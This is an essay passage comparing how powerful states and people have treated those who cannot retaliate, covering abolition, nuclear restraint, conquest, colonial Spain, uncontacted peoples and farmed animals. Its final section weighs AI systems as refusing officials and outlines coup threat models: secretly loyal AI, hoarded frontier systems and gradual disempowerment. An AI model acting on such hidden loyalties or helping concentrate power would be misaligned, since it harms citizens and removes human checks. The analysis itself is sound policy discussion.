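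Ordinary British consumers also put up with dearer sugar for only eleven years. Between 1835 and 1846, import duties that favoured sugar grown by free labour cost them £5 million or more a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, and Brazil and Cuba responded by growing much more sugar and buying more slaves to do it. By the late 1840s, traders were taking over 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest number ever. British shoppers were helping to pay for this trade while about thirty navy ships off the African coast tried to stop it.

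Britain was also much bolder with weak countries than with strong ones. It may have acted from conscience, but it chose where to act partly by which countries could retaliate. It authorised its navy to search Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and Brazil soon gave in. Britain also claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the American flag, but backed down when the United States fiercely objected. It withdrew from Cuban waters in 1858 for a similar reason.

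The campaign still shows that a strong state can accept heavy losses for people who could never repay it. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most extreme case they could find, and they know of no other that clearly meets their definition. They suggest that such action is rare because concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough by itself to motivate it, and that it may also require a movement to reform the country's own society.

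### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation explains why nuclear powers don't use these weapons on each other, but it doesn't explain as easily why they don't use them on countries that have none. The United States lost a long war in Vietnam without using one. Russia has not used one in its war in Ukraine, now in its fifth year.

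The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this to a taboo. In her account, using nuclear weapons first has become so shameful that leaders hardly consider it. Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains that a taboo differs from an ordinary preference because people's belief that the act is wrong doesn't easily change when the costs and benefits do. This is close to Nozick's side constraint. Tannenwald later told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that people think of them as different from conventional ones.

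In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested whether the American public has a nuclear taboo. They asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike, and gave different groups different odds of success for each. Respondents' choices depended largely on military usefulness, whereas a taboo should have led most of them to refuse the nuclear option even when it worked better. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011) notes that the effect grew as the nuclear weapon's advantage widened. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons said they worried about setting a dangerous precedent. That is mainly a fear of what others might do later, and it would disappear if nobody else could build the bomb.

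Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, they gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. As Stanford News (2017) describes it, the president can either send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon to try to end the war. The invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

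| Iranian civilians killed by the bomb | Civilians killed per American soldier saved | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 60% |
| 2 million | 100 | almost 60% |

The percentages come from Sagan's account of the results, which The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported. He found it politically very significant that support hardly fell when the number of dead rose twentyfold. If respondents approved in order to save lives, those in the second row valued an Iranian civilian's life at no more than a hundredth of an American soldier's. Even a threshold deontologist with a very low threshold would have trouble defending that. Moral distance seems to have made m small, and adding victims barely increased m.

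A less damning explanation is that people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. It is also much easier to approve of a president's decision in an imaginary war than to order the strike. But people's views about the past were also a poor guide to what they would approve. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that support for Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015. That same year, most of Sagan and Valentino's respondents approved of a similar or worse attack.

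Americans may be unusual, and they were judging their own government. Schwartz (2024) examines a prediction American officials made in a 1950 National Security Council paper that many people in allied countries would consider a nuclear war unjust even if Americans rallied to it. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied only which country used the weapon. The targets included Iran and a terrorist group with a deeply buried weapons laboratory. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported the attack, and they supported it no less when an allied or partner country carried it out. Leaders who expect the public in friendly countries to be horrified may therefore be mistaken. However, none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so the results only show how people judge attacks on targets that can't retaliate with them.

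### Whether leaders are more restrained than citizens

The surveys don't refute Tannenwald if it is mainly leaders who hold the nuclear taboo. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money described an obvious gap between the public and the elite. Almost nobody in either American party had talked seriously about a preventive nuclear attack on Iran, although some policymakers fifty years earlier had thought preventive nuclear war a good option. The blog interpreted this as a sign that taboos develop over time.

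That is plausible, but officials' silence has several possible causes. A president who used a nuclear weapon would face angry allies, frightened neighbours of the target and other governments that now wanted nuclear weapons of their own. A survey respondent faces none of this, so pL in the inequality is large for the president and zero for the respondent. The president could therefore be more restrained without having a stronger conscience. Testing the effect of conscience alone would require a leader who could use the weapon to great advantage and without consequences, and no such case has occurred since 1945.

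If leaders hold a conviction that many citizens would drop, the restraint depends on a small number of people. In Victorian Britain, voters punished politicians who wavered. But the surveys suggest that voters today might reward a president who used a nuclear weapon to save American soldiers, so the public would do little to restrain a president who lacked the conviction.

New weapons will also test why people object to nuclear use. Someone who objects to killing civilians has less reason to oppose a small, accurate nuclear weapon aimed at a bunker in the desert, but someone who thinks any nuclear explosion is wrong would still refuse to use it. The second attitude seems less rational because it ignores how many people die, but it would be harder to wear down gradually.

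### The rule against conquest

For most of history, states openly took land from each other. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* mentions Poland, which its neighbours partitioned several times, and Korea and Estonia, which lost their independence in 1905 and 1940. In 1945, the United Nations Charter forbade the use of force against any state's territory or independence, and since then almost no state has been eliminated by force.

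The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), attributes the decline in conquest to a norm, a rule that governments accept and expect each other to follow. Mark Zacher had made a similar case in 2001, noting that few of the forty attempts to take territory by force since the Second World War had succeeded. Fazal also describes how some states gave up very little by adopting their principles. When Woodrow Wilson defended small countries' territory during his presidency, the United States had already finished expanding west and taken the land of Native Americans, and it no longer had clear ambitions for more.

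In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Now it more often seizes a small area and hopes the victim will not go to war over it. Attackers increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman infers that the danger of war is what restrains states, and that conquest changed because war declined, not the other way round.

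If governments objected to taking land as such, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Altman found roughly that governments gave up the seizures most likely to start a war and kept making the others, as they would if they feared war. A modest conscience might also explain why they preferred places with few inhabitants, since taking an empty island wrongs fewer people than taking a province. But it doesn't explain why they preferred places without soldiers, because an undefended village belongs to its owners as much as a defended one does.

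Governments sometimes seize land they don't want very much. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of a disputed area largely fails to explain why states seize it, and that the cause is often the career incentives of military officers, who gain when others see the seizure. Because the officers benefit while the country bears the risk, a state can cross a boundary for something that would not tempt a single person who had to bear that risk.

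The rule also doesn't cover invasions that replace a government without taking land. Fazal points out that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders unchanged. Such an invasion may hurt the people living there as much as conquest would. Even so, Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* observes that almost no government now openly defends conquest. A government that wants to take land has to claim that it is doing something else, usually that it is taking back land that was already its own.

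### The rule at the end of 2026

Russia has made this claim about Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. Its 2022 invasion was also an attempt to take over an entire country, which the rule had almost eliminated. The attempt failed because Ukraine fought back. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*, the front has moved very little in two years. On 29 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to stop the fighting where the armies stood, which he called a very big compromise. Russia still demanded that Ukraine hand over the rest of Donbas.

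The United States, which did more than most countries to establish the rule, has spent the autumn looking for terms that Russia would accept. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relays an October report that Washington wanted a demilitarised zone in Donbas and would ease sanctions on Russia, while Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union. In November, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics* (2026), Washington made a new request involving Donetsk and Luhansk, which Zelensky said nobody had raised before. Donetsk was still the main obstacle when American envoys briefed the Senate on 1 December. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* reports that the incentives being considered for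 Russia included gradual sanctions relief, which could be reversed if Russia broke the agreement.

Much of what remains of the rule against conquest depends on the difference between holding land and owning it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *Zelenski spune că Ucraina este pregătită pentru o încetare a focului* that Zelensky has said Ukraine will not formally recognise Russia's annexations. A ceasefire on the current line would leave Russia holding the land it has taken, but without an agreed title to it. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if the transfer wins international recognition. Such recognition has a precedent. In 2019, the United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967.

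American foreign policy has also strained the rule. In January 2025, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an American ally. A year later, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York. By Fazal's distinction, the raid was not conquest, because the United States annexed nothing. The threat to Greenland harmed the rule more directly, even without an invasion, because it implied that a stronger country could simply take a peaceful neighbour's territory.

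The war in Ukraine is still partly evidence for the rule. The rule didn't stop Russia, but it gave other governments a reason to impose sanctions and send weapons, which helped Ukraine hold most of its land. Nobody can say how much of that help came from principle, since Russia's neighbours also feared they might be next. A government far from the war with nothing to fear from Russia has less reason to keep paying for that help.

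### What kept states back and what moved them

Ethics restrained states most when the people who held a conviction could punish those who ignored it. Dissenters were a minority in Britain, but they could bring down a government. Opponents of nuclear weapons have no similar power over an American president if most voters would approve of a useful strike. For Ukraine, the convictions that matter most are those of governments that can arm it or refuse to recognise the seizure of its territory. A country with many decent citizens may still behave badly if none of them have that kind of power.

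It also helped when a rule could not be broken slightly. Any nuclear explosion in a war would end the record of non-use since 1945, and everyone would know. By contrast, an attacker can seize land in pieces small enough that others will not fight over them. The sugar duties gave the British a similar way to compromise on slavery. They would not carry slaves, but they would buy slave-grown sugar without feeling that they had gone back on anything.

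Restraint also depended on how much it cost and whether the public noticed. The naval patrols cost Britain 0.05 percent of its income, too little for any household to feel. High sugar prices affected every household, and Parliament abandoned that sacrifice. Americans have not yet had to accept 20,000 deaths that a nuclear bomb might have prevented, and the surveys give little reason to think that most Americans would.

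The abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. Despite this moral distance, they accepted heavy losses for Africans' sake, whereas most respondents in 2015 would have let two million Iranians die. The abolitionists did not regard Africans as equals in most ways, but they believed that God would judge England by how it treated them. This belief protected distant and powerless people regardless of what they could offer or threaten, but only as long as enough voters held it.

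## How the strong have treated those who cannot retaliate

Britain's abolitionists had Parliament and a navy to enforce what they believed. Reformers in sixteenth-century Spain also won over their government, but they needed it to restrain its own settlers across an ocean. The people they hoped to protect could no longer do much to defend themselves, because European diseases had killed enormous numbers of them and Spanish armies had overthrown the Aztec and Inca rulers.

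### The law that Peru's settlers refused

The Spanish Crown rewarded conquerors with encomiendas. Each one entitled a settler to labour or tribute from a particular group of Indigenous people and required him to protect them and have them taught Christianity, but many settlers worked them to death. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held an encomienda himself, spent decades describing this to the court.

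In 1537, Pope Paul III declared that Indigenous Americans were "truly men", with a right to freedom and property even if they were not Christians. A companion letter threatened to excommunicate anyone who enslaved them. Charles V, who ruled Spain, objected to the letter as interference, and the pope withdrew it a year later, which left the declaration in place but without the threat of excommunication.

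Charles then issued the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and the granting of new encomiendas. Existing encomiendas were to return to the Crown when their holders died. Las Casas had helped persuade him, but Charles also had selfish reasons. He did not want a hereditary nobility in America, and the tribute from each returned encomienda would go to him. So we can't tell how much his conscience motivated the laws.

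The settlers in Peru had expected to leave their encomiendas to their children. When the first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, tried to enforce the laws, they rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother had conquered the Incas. In January 1546, about 700 rebels fought some 440 of the viceroy's men near Quito and killed him. Charles had already revoked the ban on inheritance in October 1545. In Mexico, the settlers were so angry that the official responsible for the laws suspended the parts they most opposed.

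His next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, arrived in Peru with pardons and news that the Crown had repealed the rules that provoked the rebellion. When the two armies met in April 1548, almost all of Pizarro's 900 men deserted or surrendered. La Gasca had Pizarro executed, then rewarded loyal settlers with encomiendas.

Moral argument had persuaded a king and changed the law, but it failed against settlers who would lose their income by obeying and had enough soldiers to refuse. In the inequality G > pL + m, a settler's gain G was his family's fortune, and the expected punishment pL was small while the nearest loyal army was weeks or months away. Charles faced a similar choice, because he might have lost Peru by insisting on the rule. He kept the ban on slavery, which threatened most encomienda holders much less.

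### The argument at Valladolid

In 1550, Charles took the unusual step of ordering a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and lawyers considered whether they were just. The panel met at Valladolid that year and again in 1551, and heard Las Casas and the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had never been to America.

Sepúlveda argued, following Aristotle, that some people are by nature fit to be ruled by others. He added that war would punish idolatry, make it easier to preach Christianity, and save the innocent victims of human sacrifice. This last argument has the same form as the liberal exception for preventing harm, which the humans in *Three Worlds Collide* use against the Babyeaters. But Sepúlveda used it to justify conquering everyone, including the people he wanted to save.

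Las Casas replied that Indigenous Americans had cities, laws and arts, and were plainly rational. He thought a war to stop the sacrifices would kill far more innocent people than the priests did. He argued that people who sacrificed human beings were offering God the most valuable thing they had, and that this mistake was hard to correct by reason alone and harder still by war. He was asking listeners who found the practice monstrous to see it from the point of view of those who practised it.

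The judges never gave a collective verdict, and both Las Casas and Sepúlveda claimed to have won. The authorities refused to let Sepúlveda print the book setting out his case, and in 1573 new royal rules replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification". But in the same decade, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo forced Indigenous villagers in Peru into new towns and made their communities send men to the silver mines. Las Casas's ideas influenced how officials described their rule more than how they treated the people under it.

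Las Casas also shows how concern for one people can leave out another. As a younger man, he suggested bringing enslaved Africans to America to relieve its Indigenous inhabitants. He later learned how the Portuguese obtained their captives and wrote that he had been wrong. Africans were no weaker than Indigenous Americans, but when he made the suggestion he had not yet thought about them in the same way.

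### Mill's exception

Three centuries later, John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of modern liberalism, also excluded most of an empire's subjects from his principle of liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. He denied this protection to children and to whole societies that he considered backward. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

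Unlike Sepúlveda, Mill thought the inferiority was temporary. A people would become entitled to liberty once its members could improve themselves through free discussion. But the ruler decides when they have reached that stage, and he would lose his empire by deciding that they have. Parents can't delay their children's adulthood in this way, because it begins at a set age.

Historians disagree about what this shows. Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), argues that the urge to rule others came from within liberalism, because liberals who believed in a single path of progress saw unfamiliar ways of life as immature. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), points out that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Jeremy Bentham all criticised European conquest a generation or two before Mill. If Pitts is right, liberals do not have to make this exception. Worryingly, though, they became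 more willing to make it as Britain became more powerful. Carlsmith limited his claim about ethics to human liberals as they now understand themselves, and Mill's example suggests this understanding can change in either direction.

### Peoples who refuse contact

Some of the weakest societies today are those that avoid all contact with outsiders. Survival International, which campaigns for them, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). They can shoot arrows at an intruder but can't stop a logging company, and they lack immunity to common diseases. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a people after first contact.

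Brazil spent decades seeking contact with isolated peoples because officials considered it progress. In 1987, after even careful, well-meant expeditions had proved deadly, it became the first country to adopt a no-contact policy. Sydney Possuelo, the first head of the government unit responsible, said that outsiders may not go in to meet isolated people, who may come out if they choose. This is very close to liberal ethics, because the state gives each group a domain and leaves it alone without having to work out what its members would want if they knew more.

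Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, can close an area to outsiders as soon as it finds evidence of an uncontacted group, but full legal recognition took between 18 and 41 years for six territories in Brazil and Peru that Survival International lists. Much of the daily protection comes from government agents and Indigenous neighbours such as the Guajajara, who watch the forest and report invasions. Uncontacted people can't go to court, so others have to do it for them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has ruled that Ecuador failed two uncontacted peoples by allowing oil extraction and illegal logging on their land.

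The Kawahiva, who may number only a few dozen, show how slowly protection can work when other people want the land. FUNAI confirmed their existence in 1999, and their territory has had some protection since 2001. In 2005, after lobbying by loggers and local politicians, a judge cancelled the protection order, which the authorities later restored. The same year, a prosecutor detained 29 people, including a former governor and a senior policeman, on suspicion of involvement in killing Kawahiva. The case stalled for lack of evidence. The Justice Ministry published the territory's borders in 2016, but in early 2025 FUNAI was still promising to finish marking them out. Meanwhile, the state government planned to pave a road three kilometres away.

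Respecting such a boundary costs a country the wages of a few guards and, above all, the income it could have earned from the land. Where the land contains timber or minerals, somebody nearly always tries to take them. According to Survival International, logging threatens nearly 65% of uncontacted groups, mining more than 40%, and drug traffickers more than 30%. It warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. This forecast comes from a campaign group and assumes that nobody intervenes, so it should be treated with some caution.

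Publicity helps protect uncontacted peoples, since shame works as a punishment only if other people find out, but it is hard to arrange for people whom nobody may visit. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) quotes someone familiar with these cases who calls them "silent genocides" and remarks that there are no television crews. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, mining companies had known about the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years before a 2023 campaign made the group more widely known. A major partner in the nickel mining there has since withdrawn. Electric car makers, who need nickel, have begun to discuss keeping mines off such land, partly because their customers and investors care.

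### Two islands under one government

A 1956 Indian regulation bars outsiders from the territory of several peoples in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands unless officials give permission. The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island, rejected repeated attempts at contact, and the government stopped making them after a campaign against the practice. It now monitors the island from a distance under a policy of "eyes on, hands off". After the 2004 tsunami, a Sentinelese man shot arrows at a helicopter. Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* recounts that an American missionary was also shot in 2018 after he kept trying to reach the islanders.

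Most of the Shompen, who live on Great Nicobar, are uncontacted. The Indian government plans to build an industrial port, a city and a military base on their land, although its own 2015 policy on the Shompen warned against a major port.

The two peoples are similarly remote from most Indians, and neither could resist the Indian army. The clearest difference is that the government has a valuable use for Great Nicobar and apparently none for North Sentinel. A second difference is that the Sentinelese shoot arrows at visitors. The arrows couldn't stop an invasion, but they make friendly visits dangerous and leave no doubt about what the islanders want. That may have made it easier to persuade officials to leave them alone.

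### Animals on farms

People kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and far more fish. Hume's account of powerless creatures, whom only kindness protects, fits these animals better than any other case, because they will never be able to take revenge, make treaties or vote.

Many people say they want farmers to treat these animals better. Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition called End the Cage Age. In 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which requires breeding sows to have enough room to turn around. Two years earlier, 78% of Massachusetts voters had approved a similar law. Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaigners' fact sheet, compares crates of about 14 square feet with the 24 square feet that each sow must now have. Los Angeles Times' *China-backed Big Pork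 wants to override 63% of California voters* (2026) describes this as a change from a small car trunk to a coat closet.

Californians could have bought pork from uncrated pigs without a law, but each shopper would have paid more for a very small effect on the industry. Proposition 12 made all pork buyers in the state pay more. Its housing standard also applied to pork from other states, so a distant producer who ignored it would lose the Californian market. This gave voters a form of hard power to use on behalf of the pigs. Pork producers challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023.

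Many producers then adapted, including some that had opposed the law. According to the campaigners' fact sheet, over 45% of American pork now comes from farms without these crates, while California and Massachusetts buy only 6% of the country's pork. If those figures are right, laws in other states and the demands of food companies must explain much of the change. The industry emphasises higher prices. The chief executive of its trade association told Cochrane (2026), in an interview for a programme made for pork producers, that loins and ribs cost 20 to 30% more in California than elsewhere.

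After losing in court, the producers turned to Congress. On 30 April 2026, the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill containing the "Save Our Bacon" provision, as Common Dreams' *The Farm Bill's 'Save Our Bacon' Provision Attacks State's Rights and Voters* (2026) reports. The provision would stop states from applying such standards to meat produced elsewhere. A Senate committee approved a version without it in September. According to IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026), Congress was due back on 30 November with the bill unfinished, and President Trump was pressing Republicans to pass it by the end of the year. A Missouri hog farmer who earns about 5% more for pigs sold in California opposes the provision. Some farmers now have a financial reason to defend a law that voters passed to protect pigs.

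### The price of a hen's freedom

The European Union banned the oldest type of battery cage in 2012, but still allows "enriched" cages with a nest and a perch. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* explains that each hen must have at least 750 square centimetres, and that the usable part is about the size of a sheet of A4 paper. In 2021, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. In July 2026, it promised again, this time to propose by the end of the year that cages be phased out for hens and for chickens raised for meat, and to make a proposal on pigs in 2027.

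A leaked draft of an EU proposal would give existing egg producers 12 years to stop using cages. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that the European Commission was expected to publish the proposal on 9 December. If the law takes effect in 2028, cages could remain in use until 2040. About 135 million hens, roughly a third of the EU's flock, lived in cages in 2025. Hens are slaughtered at about 20 months, so about seven generations could be caged during the transition.

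The Commission estimates that the reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. About 0.1 cents of that comes from ending the killing of male chicks, which leaves 0.2 cents for the other changes. At 266 eggs a year, this comes to

266 × €0.002 ≈ €0.53 per hen per year

If the estimate is an average over all eggs, and the whole cost comes from the 34.5% of hens now in cages, the estimate rises to about €1.54 per hen moved out of a cage. These figures are provisional, and a farmer who has to replace an entire building will have much more to worry about than the average cost. But shoppers would pay only about half a percent more for eggs.

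Nobody would give employers 12 years to stop keeping workers in cages because it saved €1.54 a year per worker. The saving per hen is the same, so the long delay must be mostly due to how little a hen's suffering counts. In The Brussels Times' *From the President's garden to the factory cage*, animal advocates point out that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, recently posted pictures of a hen and chicks from her garden. People who see a hen every day come to see her as an individual, but they see the hens in a shed as part of egg production.

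None of these laws gives animals a boundary in the full sense. A sow under Proposition 12 must have room to turn around, but her owner may still kill her. The reforms go no further than Hume's "laws of humanity". They also support the reply, made to Christiano's argument from cows, that people's concern for an animal may be real but much weaker than their wish to eat it.

### Whether security makes people kinder

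Other cases in these centuries were more hopeful, as many people came to care about strangers who could do nothing for them. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, notes that standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for this, because they explain concern for others by the benefits of cooperation. Some conservatives conclude that human nature narrowly limits how far such concern can spread.

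The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They compare human morality to a water flea that grows protective armour only when it detects chemical traces of predators. On their theory, people become hostile to outsiders if they grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as violence, exploitation, competition for scarce resources and disease. Without these signs, people can develop a more inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell call this morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

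The theory also explains how moral progress can reverse. Concern for outsiders may shrink if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Politicians can therefore weaken that concern by spreading false stories about foreigners. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, adds that people who think in terms of "us" and "them" treat political disputes as emergencies in which ordinary moral limits don't apply, like threshold deontologists who think the stakes are always high enough to override those limits.

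The biological part of this is uncertain. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* describes the idea that humans have a flexible tendency of this kind as speculation. But the prediction that security helps and fear harms could be true even if this account of the tendency's origin is wrong.

Spain gives the theory only weak support. As the theory predicts, Las Casas and the theologians at court had no reason to fear Indigenous Americans. But Sepúlveda was just as safe and reached the opposite conclusion. The settlers in Peru had grown rich, and they rebelled because the king, much more than their victims, threatened their income. Whether people stood to lose money by the New Laws best predicts whether they resisted them.

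Brazil's no-contact policy doesn't fit the theory well either. Brazil adopted it in 1987, a year when inflation was very high and the country suspended interest payments on much of its foreign debt. Officials changed course because they had seen contact kill people, not because the country had a surplus. The theory better explains what happens at the edge of the forest. The town of Colniza, near the Kawahiva, was once known as the homicide capital of Brazil, and the men who compete for land there live with the kind of danger that Buchanan and Powell describe.

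Farmed animals are a harder test, because they threaten no one and the richest societies in history eat them in enormous numbers. Wealth has made some concern for these animals possible, since California, Massachusetts and the European Union are all rich, but it has also made meat affordable. Buchanan and Powell could answer that they describe conditions in which concern can grow and don't claim that it always will. This defence is reasonable, but it makes their theory less useful for predicting how a secure and wealthy agent will treat creatures it has a use for.

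Fear still affects the debate. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026), the European commissioners describe the decline of livestock farming as a strategic vulnerability and promise farmers time to adapt. Trump argued for the American farm bill by declaring that food security is national security. The American campaigners also appeal to fear. In their fact sheet, they warn at length about Chinese ownership of the pork industry before discussing how much space a sow has. They are trying to protect one group of outsiders by making people more afraid of another, and Buchanan and Powell's theory doesn't obviously rule this out.

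### Weakness, price and moral distance

The weaker party was nearly helpless in all of these cases, but the outcomes ranged from a protected island to a slaughterhouse. Weakness explains why the strong had a choice, but it can't alone explain what they chose. Comparing cases that are alike in most other ways can help show what influenced that choice.

| Comparison | Main difference | What happened |
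|---|---|---|
| Spain's ban on slavery and its limit on inheriting encomiendas | Cost to the settlers | Charles kept the ban and dropped the limit |
| North Sentinel and Great Nicobar | Value of the land to outsiders | India leaves one alone and plans a port on the other |
| A hen in the garden and a hen in a cage | Moral distance | People care for one and buy eggs from the other |
| Peru's settlers and its Indigenous people | Ability to retaliate | The Crown gave way to the settlers |

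The cases in each comparison differ in more than one way. The settlers were more dangerous to Charles, but they were also closer to him in religion and language, so moral distance may explain part of his concession. A garden hen is a pet, and her owner doesn't depend on her for a living. The Sentinelese are better armed than their neighbours on Great Nicobar, at least against small parties.

What the strong stand to gain seems to matter even when they officially regard the weak as equals. International law gives uncontacted peoples the same human rights as everyone else and ownership of their land, and it prohibits any activity there without their consent, which they can't give. Officially, then, the moral distance is zero. Yet Peru's law lets companies drill, log or mine in uncontacted peoples' reserves if the government considers it in the national interest. In the inequality, G has risen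 while the official m has stayed the same. Officials may privately care less than the law requires, but they find out how much less only when the land becomes valuable.

Moral distance matters most when treating the weak better would require little sacrifice. Europeans could free their hens from cages at little cost, yet they have taken years to propose it. Distance also affects which boundaries people recognise. People who accept that the Kawahiva are people argue about how to protect their forest, while reformers who care about hens argue about how many square centimetres each bird should have. A strong agent that saw humans as most people see hens might sincerely improve our living conditions and never consider whether it had a right to keep us.

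## Whether AI systems will refuse where people would have refused

Gonzalo Pizarro lost Peru because his soldiers would not fight for him. A ruler can't search every house or guard every prison himself, so he needs other people to cross boundaries for him. Even a ruler with no scruples fails if enough of these people refuse.

People who refuse orders need not have noble reasons. Pizarro's men, for example, could expect a pardon. Subordinates can also refuse humane orders, as Peru's settlers did with the New Laws. Still, a ruler has trouble enforcing a monstrous order if many people have to help carry it out.

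On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform of East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty. The city's acting party chief telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and pulled his forces back.

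Conscience was only one of the reasons. The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected, and local officials had good reason to avoid blame for a massacre that Berlin had not clearly ordered. But conscience and fear of blame could affect the decision only because it depended on people who felt them.

Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gathered data on all known major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They argue that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than armed ones to make a regime's supporters change sides, partly because violence gives the regime a justification to hit back. According to E-International Relations' review of their later book of the same title, defections by security forces raise a campaign's probability of success by 60%. Levine, in a summary of the book, reports that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved such defections.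 The first figure may overstate the effect of refusal, since soldiers are also more likely to change sides once they expect the regime to fall.

An unlawful order is less likely to succeed when it needs the cooperation of many people who decide independently. Suppose it has to pass through ten officials, any of whom can stop it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose that copies of one AI system do all ten jobs, and the system has the same 20% chance of refusing. Copies that reason alike will all refuse or all obey, so the order succeeds 80% of the time.

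If the ruler would gain 100 from the order, his expected gain is about 11 with human officials and 80 with the machines. A ruler whose fear of punishment and moral objection together weigh 40 would therefore hold back with the officials and go ahead with the machines, even though his conscience and the law are the same in both cases. In reality, officials don't decide independently, and a ruler can dismiss one who refuses and look for someone more obedient. But he has to keep finding such people, and each dismissal warns others about what he is planning.

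### Replacing the people who could refuse

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry that rulers may stop needing people who could refuse their orders. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI systems became better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, a small group or even one person could have this work done without asking anyone who might object. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies would be best placed to try. An established democracy might not be safe either, because its protection also depends on officials who refuse unlawful orders.

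A coup of this kind could take several forms. A head of state might openly insist that military AI systems obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a system to be loyal to him, then sell it to an unsuspecting government. Or a company's leaders might keep their strongest system to themselves and use it before anyone else had a comparable one. Secret loyalty is especially worrying because the officials who could object would not know about it.

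People could also lose the power to refuse without anyone plotting to take it, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. Firms and governments might replace their workers, clerks and soldiers one at a time, each time because a machine did the job better or more cheaply. A government that drew its taxes from automated companies and its security from automated forces would need little from its citizens, so their strikes would have little effect. No official would receive a wicked order that he could refuse, and many of the individual replacements would look sensible.

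Human refusal has often failed, so these arguments shouldn't make us nostalgic for it. Hardly any of the robbers in Cologne refused to take strangers' money. A ruler can threaten soldiers' families and take away their pensions. An AI system has neither, so a ruler would have fewer ways to frighten it into obeying an order it objected to.

A tyrant might be able to retrain an AI system that refused his orders, or replace it with one that didn't object. He can imprison a general who refuses, but he can't easily change the general's conscience. AI systems could therefore check a tyrant as reluctant officials do only if nobody in power could secretly change what the systems were willing to do.

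If that were possible, machines might be safer than people. In the example, the ten officials stop the order about 89% of the time. A single AI system that was 99% likely to refuse such orders would stop it more often, however many of the ten jobs its copies did. But stopping the order would then depend on one set of values, and a mistake in training would affect every copy.

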